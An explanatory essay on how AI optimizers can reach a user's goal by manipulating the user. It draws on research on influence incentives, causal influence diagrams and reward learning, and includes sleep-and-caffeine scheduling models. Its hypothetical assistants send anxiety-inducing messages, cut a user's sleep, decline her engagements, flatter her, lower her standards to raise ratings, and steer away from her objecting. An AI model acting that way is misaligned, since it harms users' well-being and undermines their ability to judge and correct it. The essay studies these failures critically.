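# When an AI Reaches a Person's Goal by Changing the Person: Sleep, Mood, Routine and the Limits on Permissible Means

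## Changing the task or changing the person

Software can help people reach a goal by working on the task, for instance by drafting a letter or finding a faster method. It can also work on the person, by getting them to sleep at another hour, feel differently, keep to a routine or expect less. Human helpers do both. A tutor may correct a pupil's essay or teach the pupil to write a better one, and the pupil usually knows which is happening. An AI system may choose between them by a calculation that nobody inspects, and the person may never learn what produced the result.

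An outcome optimizer is a system that chooses its actions by how much each is likely to raise a measured result. A lever is anything the system can change to move that result. Task levers act on the task itself, while person levers work through the person's body, mood, beliefs, habits, schedule or surroundings. For example, checking a user's bibliography is a task lever because it saves her time whether or not she changes, while reminding her to start earlier is a person lever because it saves time only if she does.

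Two more terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a score. The reward is the number that developers train or instruct a system to make as large as possible, and the policy is the rule the system uses to pick an action in each situation. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard model before extending it. In that model, the reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the present situation s, the action a and the situation s′ that follows, and the best policy is the one with the largest expected sum of rewards. A longer report and a more frightened author are both changes in s′, and nothing in the formula marks the second as a change to a person.

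### A report due on Friday

The following example, with invented numbers, will serve for the whole discussion. A woman asks an assistant to get her report done by Friday. She is six working hours short. The assistant can use only one lever, and its reward is the number of working hours that the lever gains:

- take over the formatting and references: 5 hours
- bring her bedtime forward with lights and prompts, so that she starts earlier and fresher: 6 hours
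- cut her sleep and time her caffeine: 7 hours
- decline her evening engagements: 8 hours
- send messages that keep her anxious, so that she does not stop: 9 hours

A plain optimizer sends the messages. Formatting is the only task lever on the list, and it leaves her an hour short. If it had saved ten hours, the same optimizer would have chosen it and bothered nobody. Suppose the designers change the reward so that hours beyond the sixth count for nothing. The four person levers then tie, and formatting still scores lower. Her anxiety is not part of the reward, so it has no effect on the system's choice.

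How much the assistant has done depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened without it or under some default policy. Without the assistant, the woman misses her deadline by six hours, goes to bed at her usual time and sees her friends. The messages gain nine hours against that baseline and four against a default policy of taking over the formatting. Side effects need a baseline too. She would probably have worried anyway as Friday came closer, so the assistant caused only the extra worry.

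### Two failures

Suppose the messages work. The report is complete and good by Friday, but the woman would have refused to get it done that way if anyone had asked her.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives an extreme example of this kind of failure in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). A man in a wheelchair owns an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. His mother is inside a burning building, so he sets the device to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The report example follows the same pattern. If the anxious messages are forbidden, the optimizer declines her engagements to gain eight hours. If that is forbidden too, it cuts her sleep to gain seven. It has only five levers, so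 after a few prohibitions it turns to formatting. A system with access to someone's home, inbox and calendar has far more levers to rule out.

Another detail in the story bears even more directly on reaching a goal by changing the person. The device has a button for users who regret their wish, and it steers away from futures in which anyone presses it. A burning beam kills the man before he can reach the button, so he never registers a complaint. A milder case would be an assistant that developers score on how seldom its user objects, and that leaves her too tired to object.

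In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note saying that the story is about the complexity of human values, and that he had never meant it as proof that an AI could not understand them. The caveat also applies to the report example. The assistant may accurately predict that the woman would hate the messages, but it sends them anyway if her hating them does not reduce its reward.

In the other failure, the measure improves but the work is left undone or done badly. Suppose the reward is now the woman's own rating of her report on Friday. The assistant can raise the rating by improving the report, or by spending the week persuading her to be satisfied with a thinner one. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in which Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. Its training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat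 well. She ends up eating badly but is, in their words, "truly satisfied", so the score is accurate. She endorses the result, though she might have found it horrifying when she made the request.

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) count it as reward hacking when a system nudges users towards wants that are easier to fulfil. Reward hacking means raising a score by a strategy that defeats the score's purpose. Their other example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to create more mess to clean up. They use "social reward hacking" for cases in which a system uses social cues such as flattery to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being.

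Researchers who rely on questionnaires have met the same difficulty without any AI involved. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "response shift" to a 1979 study of a programme meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, though in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. The investigators supposed that the participants had changed their internal standard of what counts as dogmatic. Vanier and colleagues define response shift as a change in the score that change in the thing measured does not fully explain. In one of their examples, a patient rates his back pain at 5 out of 10, then experiences the severe pain of renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. In *Response shifting*, a review of qualitative health research, all 14 included studies inferred shifts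 of this sort, but all 14 had looked for them, so the count cannot show how common they are.

The 1979 investigators proposed a remedy, the "then-test", in which people rate their earlier selves again after the programme, so that both ratings use the later standard. Asking the woman on Friday what she would have thought of the thinner report on Monday might help in a similar way. But her answer would depend on memory, and Vanier and colleagues point out that people reconstruct their past states partly from their beliefs about how much they have changed. A reader who never spoke to the assistant would be a better judge and would catch the thin report at once. However, that reader would also pass the report that the woman finished in a state of dread, because there is nothing wrong with the report itself. Inspecting a report doesn't show whether it was produced by means she rejects, so someone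 has to examine the means as well.

### Why a ban on person levers fails

The simplest rule would let an AI change the task but not the person. That rule would forbid teaching, therapy and coaching, which work by changing the person and which many users want. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of an analysis by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, reports that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day and that about one in ten involved tutoring in mid-2025, which works out to about 250 million a day. Some of those users no doubt only wanted their homework done, but many must have wanted to understand something new.

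Sleep restriction therapy, a treatment for insomnia, is uncomfortably similar to the report example. Patients cut their time in bed to match the hours they actually sleep, which builds up the drive to sleep. *The Adherence Conundrum of Sleep Restriction Therapy for Insomnia* reports that patients often find this hard and fear being sleepy during the day. Therapists sometimes negotiate the schedule with them. The treatment still works, and trials found that restricting and regularizing time in bed helped more than regularizing it alone.

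Software can now set the sleep schedule. The app in *Assessing the Short-Term Efficacy of Digital Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Insomnia* uses the user's sleep diary to compute sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep. At 85% or more, it keeps the schedule as it is, or adds 20 minutes if the user reports being sleep deprived. Below 85%, it recommends a range that starts at the previous week's average sleep, with a floor of five hours. The app restricts the patient's time in bed, much as the assistant does to gain its seven hours, but the patient came for this treatment, and its aim is to improve the patient's sleep.

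A ban on person levers would be hard to state. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that influence on people's preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable, since any tool makes some actions easier than others and people come to want what they have learned to do. They note that schools cultivate fairness and self-control on purpose, and that public health bodies treat the wish to smoke as a legitimate target for change. Even the formatting lever has some effect on the woman, who may in time forget how to format her own references. Kirk and colleagues mention "friction by design", deliberate obstacles to using AI help, as a way to keep such skills alive, but this is also a person lever.

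Holding a person to what they first wanted is not neutral either. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that developers optimize for the initial preferences of its user, Charlie. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot is likely to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

The remaining question is which ways of changing the person are permissible. Kirk and colleagues accept that an assistant might use information and sound argument to help someone change, "if this is sought by the user". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes the permissibility of influence depend on context, including what developers know that users do not, and who receives the benefits and burdens. This seems right, but it gives an assistant that controls the bedroom lights very little to act on.

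### Changing the world and changing oneself

The distinction between task and person levers is close to one in psychology. In *Changing the World and Changing the Self*, Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder (1982) proposed that people who are passive, withdrawn or submissive are often pursuing control in another way, whereas other theorists had read such behavior as a sign of giving up on control. Primary control is the attempt to change the world to fit one's needs. Secondary control is the attempt to fit in with the world, for example by lowering expectations to avoid disappointment or by finding meaning in events one cannot change. The woman exercises primary control if she asks her manager for an extension, and secondary control if she decides she can live with a plainer report.

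Rothbaum and colleagues defined the best adaptation as a coordination of primary and secondary control, and did not regard secondary control as a defect. They wrote that neither process exists in a pure form and that people mix the two whenever they negotiate or compromise. The later life-span theory of control, as *The Mediating Role of Chinese College Students' Control Strategies* summarizes it, holds that people prefer primary control and that it has greater adaptive value because it lets them shape their environment to their own needs. *An Online Survey Testing Factorial Invariance* describes theories in which secondary control becomes more important with age and carries more weight in interdependent cultures than in independent ones. These theories lend some support to trying to change the task first, but they do not yield a ratio that an assistant could apply to everybody.

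The distinction also needs care when a machine is involved, because Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder were writing about people who adjust themselves. When the assistant lowers the woman's standards, the assistant exercises the control, since she is part of its environment and it has changed her to suit its reward. The result only looks like secondary control on her part because she has come to terms with a thin report.

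### Sorting the person levers

Health psychologists already sort influences on behaviour. *The behaviour change wheel* (Michie, van Stralen and West, 2011) reviewed 19 existing frameworks and built a new one around three conditions that behaviour requires. These are capability, which may be physical or psychological; opportunity, physical or social; and motivation, reflective (plans and evaluations) or automatic (emotions and impulses).

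The scheme helps a designer work out what would make a behaviour happen, but it is less useful for asking whether the person would mind. One of its nine types of intervention is persuasion, which *Behaviour change interventions to promote health and well-being among older migrants* defines as "using communication to induce positive or negative feelings or stimulate action". By that definition, the anxious messages and a good argument for starting early are both persuasion.

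Sorting levers by what they act on is more useful here, because this tracks what the person stands to lose. A lever can act on her body, mood, beliefs and standards, routine and schedule, or surroundings. Four other properties also matter: whether she can see the lever at work and tell what it is for, whether she can undo the change, whether she asked for it, and how much it harms the rest of her life. The table shows these properties for each lever in the report example, with the thinner report added as a sixth.

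| Lever | Hours gained | Acts on | Visible | Reversible | Asked for | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting and references | 5 | the task | yes | yes | yes | slight |
| Earlier bedtime | 6 | surroundings, routine | prompts yes, lights perhaps not | yes, within days | no | shorter evenings |
| Less sleep, timed caffeine | 7 | body | partly | mostly, with rest | no | tiredness, risk of accidents |
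| Declined engagements | 8 | schedule | only if she checks | no, the evenings have gone | no | friendships |
| Anxious messages | 9 | mood | messages yes, purpose no | uncertain | no | the whole week |
| Talk of a thinner report | 0 | beliefs and standards | talk yes, purpose no | doubtful | no | the quality of her work |

The example is built so that the hours rise as the answers get worse, but real interventions may not follow that pattern. The categories also overlap, since dimmed lights are part of her surroundings and also act on her body.

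Changes to a person's surroundings deserve some suspicion because they are so mild. Research on self-control separates strategies that change the situation, such as choosing a vegetarian-friendly restaurant, from mental strategies, such as willpower. *Self‐control strategies to reduce meat consumption* describes a model that predicts changing the situation works better because it can prevent the conflict from arising, though the evidence is mixed. People who arrange their own surroundings know they have done so, but if an assistant dims the lights at ten, the woman may just feel sleepy and have no chance to disagree.

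One of these properties can also be present without the others. Sleep restriction therapy is hard on patients, but they agree to it knowing that. Whether a person asked for a change is also a matter of degree. The woman asked for a finished report, and it would be a stretch to read that as a request about her friends. Reversibility is hardest to judge when the change is to a person's beliefs or standards. She can go back to her old bedtime once she notices that she misses it, but if the assistant has talked her out of caring about a thorough report, she may never want her old standard back.

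## Why optimization favours changing the person

In the report example, the assistant was bound to send the anxious messages because they were given the largest number. Real systems don't come with a list of options and numbers, so we still need to show that actions that change the person will tend to be among a system's best options even when its developers never thought of manipulating anyone.

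Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that the incentive to change users arises by default. If an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with abilities as broad as a human's, has any goal that involves dealing with users, it has an instrumental incentive to "optimize" them too, because changing them is a means to the goal. He adds a case closer to ordinary assistants, in which a system that takes instructions will forecast greater success in futures where its instructions are easier. For example, a woman who has come to want a less thorough report gives easier instructions. The system can prefer that future without any ill will, just by comparing its forecasts.

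Yudkowsky asserts this in a few sentences. Other researchers have worked out when it holds.

### Reading an incentive off a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision. It has a node for the system's choice, a node for its reward and further nodes for the facts in between, with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to predict what a system will have reason to influence. For the report example, the diagram has these paths:

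- choice → references formatted → hours gained
- choice → bedtime → alertness → hours gained
- choice → sleep and caffeine → waking hours → hours gained
- choice → calendar → free evenings → hours gained
- choice → messages → anxiety → time at the desk → hours gained

Another arrow runs from the calendar to the woman's friendships, but no arrow leads on from there. There is also an arrow from the Friday deadline to her anxiety, but none from the assistant's choice to the deadline.

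A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when it has reason to influence that variable as a way of changing its reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that this incentive can exist exactly when a directed path runs from the system's choice, through the variable, to the reward. Her anxiety, bedtime and free evenings lie on such paths. Her friendships are excluded because nothing leads from them to the hours gained, and the deadline is excluded because the assistant cannot influence it without access to her manager's inbox.

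The formal definition is a thought experiment. Let U be the total reward and X the variable in question. X_d is the value that X would take if the system chose d, and U(X_d) is the reward if X alone took that value while everything else stayed as the system's actual choice left it. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some alternative d gives

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U],

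where E is the expected value given what the system observes when it chooses.

In the example, the assistant's best choice is the messages, which gain nine hours. If it made that choice but the woman were only as calm as she would be had it merely formatted her references, the nine hours would disappear, so there is an incentive on her anxiety. If instead her friendships were in the state that a week of declined dinners would leave them in, the nine hours would remain, so there is no incentive on her friendships. If she also went to bed early, and the gains simply added up, the total would be 15 hours. There is therefore an incentive on her bedtime, even though the assistant, allowed only one option, leaves it alone. The definition covers everything that would be useful to change, including things the best single choice may not change.

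If no path leads from the choice to X, then X_d equals X whatever the system does. If no path leads from X to the reward, changing X doesn't change the reward. In either case, the system has no incentive to change X. For the other half of the proof, Everitt and colleagues show that any diagram with a complete path allows some set of quantities for which the incentive exists. A complete path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible, since the same diagram describes a woman who never reads her messages and one who lies awake over them.

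An earlier version of the theory required only a path from the variable to the reward. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that this gave a chess program an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to bring that about. Requiring a path from the choice to the variable as well means that a new action can give a system a new incentive, even if its objective stays the same. In an example from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), a system recommends a daily calorie intake and is rewarded for the user's fitness. Physical activity also affects fitness, so the system would gain from raising it, but in this diagram a calorie recommendation has no effect on activity. If the same system could also send reminders to walk, the path would be complete. Assistants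 can gain ways to change a person in the same way, as users give them access to calendars, thermostats and lights one by one.

Some of these incentives concern information. In the fitness example, better firmware for the step counter would not directly improve fitness, but it would make the step count more accurate and the advice better. A system can also make the person easier to predict. *Agent Incentives* describes a recommender rewarded for clicks, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that it may show posts that stir strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. By the same logic, a scheduling assistant benefits when a user keeps fixed hours, whether or not those hours suit her.

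If the reward is the woman's own rating of her report, the assistant can raise it by improving the references or by flattering her. Every path to a higher rating runs through her opinion, so a rule that cuts all such paths cannot separate the two and would leave nothing to reward. One response is to use path-specific objectives, which count some paths and ignore others.

A diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Whether optimization favours changing the person depends on the benefits and drawbacks of doing so. The report has only enough references for five hours of formatting, whereas the woman's time and mood affect everything she does. Many of the harms from changing how she spends her time or how she feels, such as lost friendships, aren't counted in the reward.

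An agent can change a person more effectively when it knows them. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), on personal agents that stay with a user over time, warns that an agent which has learned someone's routines and emotional states can choose moments when they are lonely, tired or overloaded. For example, a plea to keep writing may be more likely to work at midnight than at noon. The paper traces manipulation, dependency and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to the use of such knowledge for immediate compliance, engagement or commercial value.

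### When the AI can change the person who scores it

In many systems the person does the scoring, through ratings, clicks or questionnaires. A change to her then changes the score she gives to everything else. Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover this. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process keeps that model's situations s and actions a, and has three further parts:

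- the person's possible cognitive states, θ
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability of the next situation and the next cognitive state together

The cognitive state includes anything in the person that affects how she would evaluate an outcome, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action is an input to the transition rule, so it can change both what happens and what she thinks of it.

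Psychologists have plenty of evidence that cognitive states change. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which hunger and arousal alter people's impatience, and other research in which people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences were weak or uncertain. People who ask an assistant what to do probably often have weak or uncertain preferences.

To measure influence, Carroll and colleagues use as their baseline an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. The person still changes under it, since she would have changed anyway. Write ξ^θ for the sequence of cognitive states she passes through. A policy π influences her if

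P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop),

that is, if it makes some sequences more or less likely than inaction would. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences her.

This definition does not refer to intent, and it is broader than the instrumental control incentive because it includes side effects. Suppose the best plan cuts the woman's sleep, and the lost sleep makes her like her job less. The plan has influenced her, even if her view of the job does not affect the hours gained. The definition also requires that doing nothing be an option. A recommender always shows something, so for one of their examples Carroll and colleagues use as the default the news that a system based on upvotes would show, a choice they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

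In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob gives inaction a score of 10 and conspiracy content a score of −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposures at 100 and inaction at −100. If the system then does nothing for a step, he returns to his natural state. One of the eight objectives they compare is to maximize the sum of Bob's scores, each taken from the state he is in at the time. Of the eight, this is the closest to what recommenders trained by reinforcement learning do when they maximize engagement.

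| Steps counted | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over three or more steps, the later rewards from influencing Bob outweigh the first loss of 100, so a system that counts that many steps accepts the loss. Bob initially wanted the system never to show him conspiracy content, even if he later became a conspiracy theorist.

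The same numbers also fit a case that many people would judge differently from Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When she is energized, she scores nudges at 100. A system that maximises total reward over three steps will nudge her, and she may well be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a problem may not be enough to identify the right behaviour. A developer who looked only at the learned rewards could not tell Diana's trainer from Bob's recommender.

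Optimization can even favour influence that the person rejects in every state she might be in. In another example, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her natural state. Once influenced, she scores them at 25 and 20. In both states, she would rather the system did nothing. Over two steps, doing nothing both times totals 10, but influencing her first and then doing nothing totals 25. The influenced state adds 20 points to both scores, so a system that maximizes the total will influence her. Similarly, an assistant that depends on ratings gains when the user is cheerful, whatever the quality of its work.

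### Why no horizon is safe

The optimization horizon is how far ahead a system counts the consequences of its actions. Bob would have been safe from a system that looked only two steps ahead, which suggests keeping horizons short.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about long ones. Their theorem applies to finite settings without randomness in which the person has two cognitive states, natural (θ₀) and influenced (θ₁). Some action in a reachable situation moves her into the influenced state, and nothing moves her back. Let r̄ be the average reward per step over an endless run, s₀ the starting situation and s₁ the situation just after the influence. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

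r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε

for some positive ε, where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never influence her. Then, for a sufficiently long horizon, every optimal policy influences her. In words, if the influenced person can yield even slightly more reward per step in the long run, a patient enough optimizer will influence her. The proof works because reaching the influenced state takes a limited number of steps and so has a limited cost, while the advantage keeps growing with every further step counted. Bob can revert, so his case falls outside the theorem, though it comes out the same way.

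Suppose the woman keeps the assistant on after Friday and rates its work every week. Honest work gets a 6. If the assistant spends the first week lowering her standards, she is irritated and gives it a 1, but from then on she gives its thinner reports an 8. It loses 5 points in the first week and gains 2 in each later week, so lowering her standards gives the assistant a higher total over four weeks or more. If she gave the thinner reports only a 6.1, the total would still be higher over 52 weeks or more.

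A short horizon rules out plans that take too long to carry out or to produce a reward, but it doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations. A system with a horizon of one step always picks clickbait, while a system that replans with a longer horizon shows ordinary news. They report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that this succeeded. Like clickbait, the anxious messages work within the hour and do their damage later.

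A fixed end date creates a similar problem even for a system that plans far ahead. When the clickbait example runs for a set number of steps, the optimal policy shows news until the last step and then switches to clickbait, because the lost trust can no longer reduce its reward. Likewise, an assistant that counts results only through Friday has no reason to avoid leaving the woman worse off on Saturday.

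A longer horizon makes the system account for these losses, but it also makes new plans possible. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender that gives up clickbait once its horizon grows, but then has enough time to learn how to make its users addicted. There may also be no horizon beyond which a given kind of influence always stays optimal. In one of their examples, inaction earns 1 at every step, while influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another example, the optimal choice alternates forever between odd and even horizons, though they think such cases are very unlikely in practice.

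It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender might choose each video by predicting how long the viewing session will last, with no explicit planning. If its developers keep retraining the predictor on the data it collects, the procedure amounts to a standard method of long-horizon optimization. With accurate enough predictions, it converges on the policy that explicit long-term planning would produce. Real predictions are noisy and audiences change, and Carroll and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied how much this weakens the effect. Still, a developer could truthfully say that the code only ranks the next video while being wrong about how far ahead the system effectively plans.

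### A habit pursued for its own sake

In the cases so far, the system changes the person because this helps it reach something else. A system can also change the person because its learned reward function rewards the change itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with a woman called Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, her assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Similarly, when the woman with a report due goes to bed at ten so that she can finish it, a system that learns from her choices may mistakenly conclude that she likes going to bed at ten.

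Marklund and colleagues use a three-state model to show how much harm a small error of this kind can do. The common state, where little happens, is worth 0. The instrumental goal, a means that the person finds unpleasant, is worth −1. The terminal goal, which the person wants for itself, is worth a large amount M. After reaching the terminal goal, the system returns to the common state, which it has only a small probability ε of leaving at each step. It can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely.

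If M is 100 and ε is 1 in 100, a full round lasts about 102 steps and earns 99, or a little under 1 per step, and no policy does better. If the learned reward credits the instrumental goal with 5 instead of −1, a full round earns about 1 per step under this learned reward, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The system therefore stays there for good, and the person gets −1 at every step, which is the worst result the model allows. In the report example, the assistant would send the woman to bed at ten every night and the report would never get finished.

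Their general result uses the value of a state, V*, which measures the reward that one can expect to follow from being in it. A learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from scale and a constant,

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*,

where r is the true reward and β is above 0 and at most 1. However small β is, the three-state model ends in the worst outcome once M is large enough and ε small enough.

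Common methods of learning rewards can produce this error. They collect people's choices between short stretches of behaviour and assume that people judge each stretch by the reward within it. But people also consider where a stretch will leave them, just as a car buyer considers how well a car will age. The methods then record good prospects as present reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way, and the data consist of unlimited comparisons between single steps that link all the states, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant. With longer stretches, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

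A setting is fragile when the thing people want is rare and a means to it, with no value of its own, is always available. For example, a person rarely finishes a report but goes to bed every day. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists expose patients to a trigger and ask them to resist the compulsion, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. A system that had learned to value short abstentions might keep a patient at one minute indefinitely, because a cured patient leaves and the reward stops. Marklund and colleagues expect that a well-intentioned provider would notice and fix this, but that the system might then pursue another means instead.

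Their theorem covers only the three-state model, and they say that their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings. They also give an example from a trained system. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a reward learned from people. The player has to climb a ladder to complete the level. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there because it received the learned reward for being there.

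### From incentive to behaviour

In the game, researchers could watch the learned reward rise as the agent climbed. The evidence about assistants and recommenders is much less direct. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour only "imperfectly", and it assumes a system that is "smart enough" to do what serves its goal. A real system may never try an action that would serve its goal during training, or may misjudge the action's effect, and developers may filter its output. Carroll and colleagues offer their examples as proof that each objective can fail, but they leave open whether recommenders now in use have learned to influence people in harmful ways over the long term. They point to clickbait and chatbot sycophancy as documented behaviour that fits their model. The fit is suggestive, but a chatbot could also flatter people because it learned from a lot of polite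 text.

The opposite mistake is to infer safety from an arrow's absence from a diagram. Everitt and colleagues caution in their 2019 paper that a diagram is often only an approximation. They mention that the right sequence of moves can make a Super Mario game run arbitrary code. Few people drawing a diagram of that game would have included an arrow for this possibility.

*Agent Incentives* observes that designers often know the causal links in a system because they built it. This is true of the reward and the permissions, but much less so of the user. Her body determines whether dimming the lights at ten makes the woman fall asleep earlier, and whether an earlier night gives her another hour of useful work.

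## Sleep, caffeine, light and working hours as control inputs

Researchers can predict the causal links that run through the woman's body better than any others in the report example. Sleep scientists have equations for how alert a person will be at a given hour after a given amount of sleep. Several groups have used these equations to build algorithms that choose when someone should sleep, drink coffee, sit in bright light or work. Engineers call such quantities control inputs, which are the variables a controller can set to steer a system. Here the system is a person, usually a soldier or a shift worker.

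These algorithms can work only by changing the person. Users see each recommendation before they act on it, so they are not deceived. That makes it easier to see how much depends on what the designers chose to count and what they held fixed.

### Sleep pressure and the body clock

The standard account of sleep has two parts and is more than four decades old (Borbély, 2022, *The two-process model of sleep regulation*). One part is sleep pressure, which builds while a person is awake and falls during sleep. It comes partly from adenosine, a by-product of the brain's energy use that accumulates during the day and inhibits the circuits that keep people awake. Caffeine blocks adenosine's receptors, so drinking coffee makes a person feel less sleep pressure without removing it.

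The other part is the body clock, which runs on a cycle of about a day and is set by light. *Postoperative cognitive dysfunction*, a review of light, sleep and surgery, describes a waking signal from the clock that strengthens through the day and peaks shortly before bedtime. If an assistant sends the woman to bed an hour early without first using light to shift her clock, she will be trying to fall asleep when this signal is near its peak.

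Tao, Julius and Wen (2026), in *Alertness Optimization for Shift Workers Using a Physiology-based Mathematical Model*, give a common version of the equations for sleep pressure. The pressure H lies between 0 and 1, and time t is in hours:

- awake: dH/dt = (1 − H)/18.2
- asleep: dH/dt = −H/4.2

Suppose the woman gets up at seven with a sleep pressure of 0.10. By eleven at night it has risen to 0.63. Eight hours of sleep bring it down to 0.09, and five hours bring it down to 0.19. The last three hours account for less than a fifth of the overnight drop, so an optimizer that used only this equation would assign only a small penalty to replacing them with work.

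Short nights do more harm when they continue. In *Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction*, one group had five hours a night for sleep and another had six and a half. Vigilance worsened at similar rates in both groups during the first week, but much faster in the five-hour group during the second.

The US Army's Unified Model of Performance allows for this with a sleep debt that grows over days with less than eight hours of sleep, and it also includes the effect of caffeine. The model predicts results on the psychomotor vigilance test, which *Forecasting psychomotor vigilance test performance from facial videos* (Abe, 2025) describes as a widely used measure of alertness. In the test, a counter appears on a screen at unpredictable intervals of 2 to 10 seconds, and the person presses a button as fast as possible each time. The test usually lasts ten minutes.

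*2B-Alert Web 2.0, an Open-Access Tool for Predicting Alertness* (Reifman, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Army group has checked its models against data from nearly 1,200 people in more than 50 studies. In one of these checks, about 87% of the predictions fell within two standard errors of the measured group average. The paper also matches reaction times to equivalent blood alcohol concentrations. A mean of 339 milliseconds, reached after 19 hours awake, corresponds to 0.06%, at which a driver is about twice as likely as a sober one to cause an accident.

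The model's errors are larger in some conditions than in others. *Changes in performance and bio-mathematical model performance predictions* compared the predictions of several such models with the performance of crews on a 45-day simulated space mission. All the models predicted average performance well, but after five-hour nights the crews did worse at midday and before bed than predicted. The crews could not have caffeine after 2 p.m., which may explain part of the gap. The errors still matter because people mostly use these models after short nights.

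### An algorithm that prescribes caffeine

2B-Alert is the Army group's tool for putting the model to use, as a website and a phone app. In the web version that Reifman and colleagues describe, the user enters four things:

- a schedule of sleep and waking, for up to 30 days
- the hours when she needs to be alert
- the slowest mean reaction time she will accept in those hours (300 milliseconds unless she changes it)
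- the most caffeine she will take in any 24 hours (400 milligrams unless she changes it, and at most 1,500)

The designers added their own rules for caffeine. Each dose must be 100, 200 or 300 milligrams, where 100 milligrams is about the amount in a cup of coffee. Doses must fall on the hour and at least two hours apart, and the caffeine in the blood must stay below the peak that a single 400-milligram dose would produce.

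The algorithm then searches for a schedule of caffeine doses. For each candidate schedule, the model predicts reaction times during the hours that matter. The score penalizes equally the total amount by which the predictions exceed the user's limit and the worst single prediction. The algorithm finishes in seconds because it generates only candidates that are likely to help, and it tries to meet the limit with as little caffeine as possible.

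Reifman and colleagues show the output for someone who sleeps from 1 to 6 a.m. and needs to be alert from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. The tool recommends 100 milligrams of caffeine at 7 a.m. on the first day, 200 on the second, and 300 on the third and fourth, split between 7 and 10 a.m. The dose triples by the third day because the sleep debt keeps growing and the algorithm cannot change the person's sleep. If the woman with the report used the tool to get through a week of five-hour nights, it would help her keep up a schedule that was wearing her out.

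*Caffeine dosing strategies to optimize alertness during sleep loss* (2018) introduced the search method. It compared the algorithm's schedules with the doses that volunteers had received in four earlier experiments. The algorithm improved predicted performance by up to 64% with the same total caffeine, or matched the volunteers' performance with up to 65% less. Both figures are the best results from computer simulations, and no volunteer followed the new schedules.

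In 2022, Reifman and colleagues simulated four more situations and compared the tool with the Army's guidelines, which prescribe fixed 200-milligram doses. In the table, impairment is the average number of milliseconds by which predicted reaction times exceeded the chosen limit during the hours that mattered.

| Situation | Total caffeine in mg, Army / tool | Impairment in ms, Army / tool | Hours beyond the 0.06% alcohol equivalent, Army / tool |
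|---|---|---|---|
| Awake for 30 hours | 800 / 800 | 48 / 21 | 3.4 / 0 |
| Five-hour nights, morning shifts | 2,000 / 1,900 | 8 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Five-hour nights, evening shifts | 2,000 / 1,700 | 18 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Night shifts, split daytime and evening sleep | 1,000 / 1,000 | 45 / 29 | 14.6 / 3.1 |

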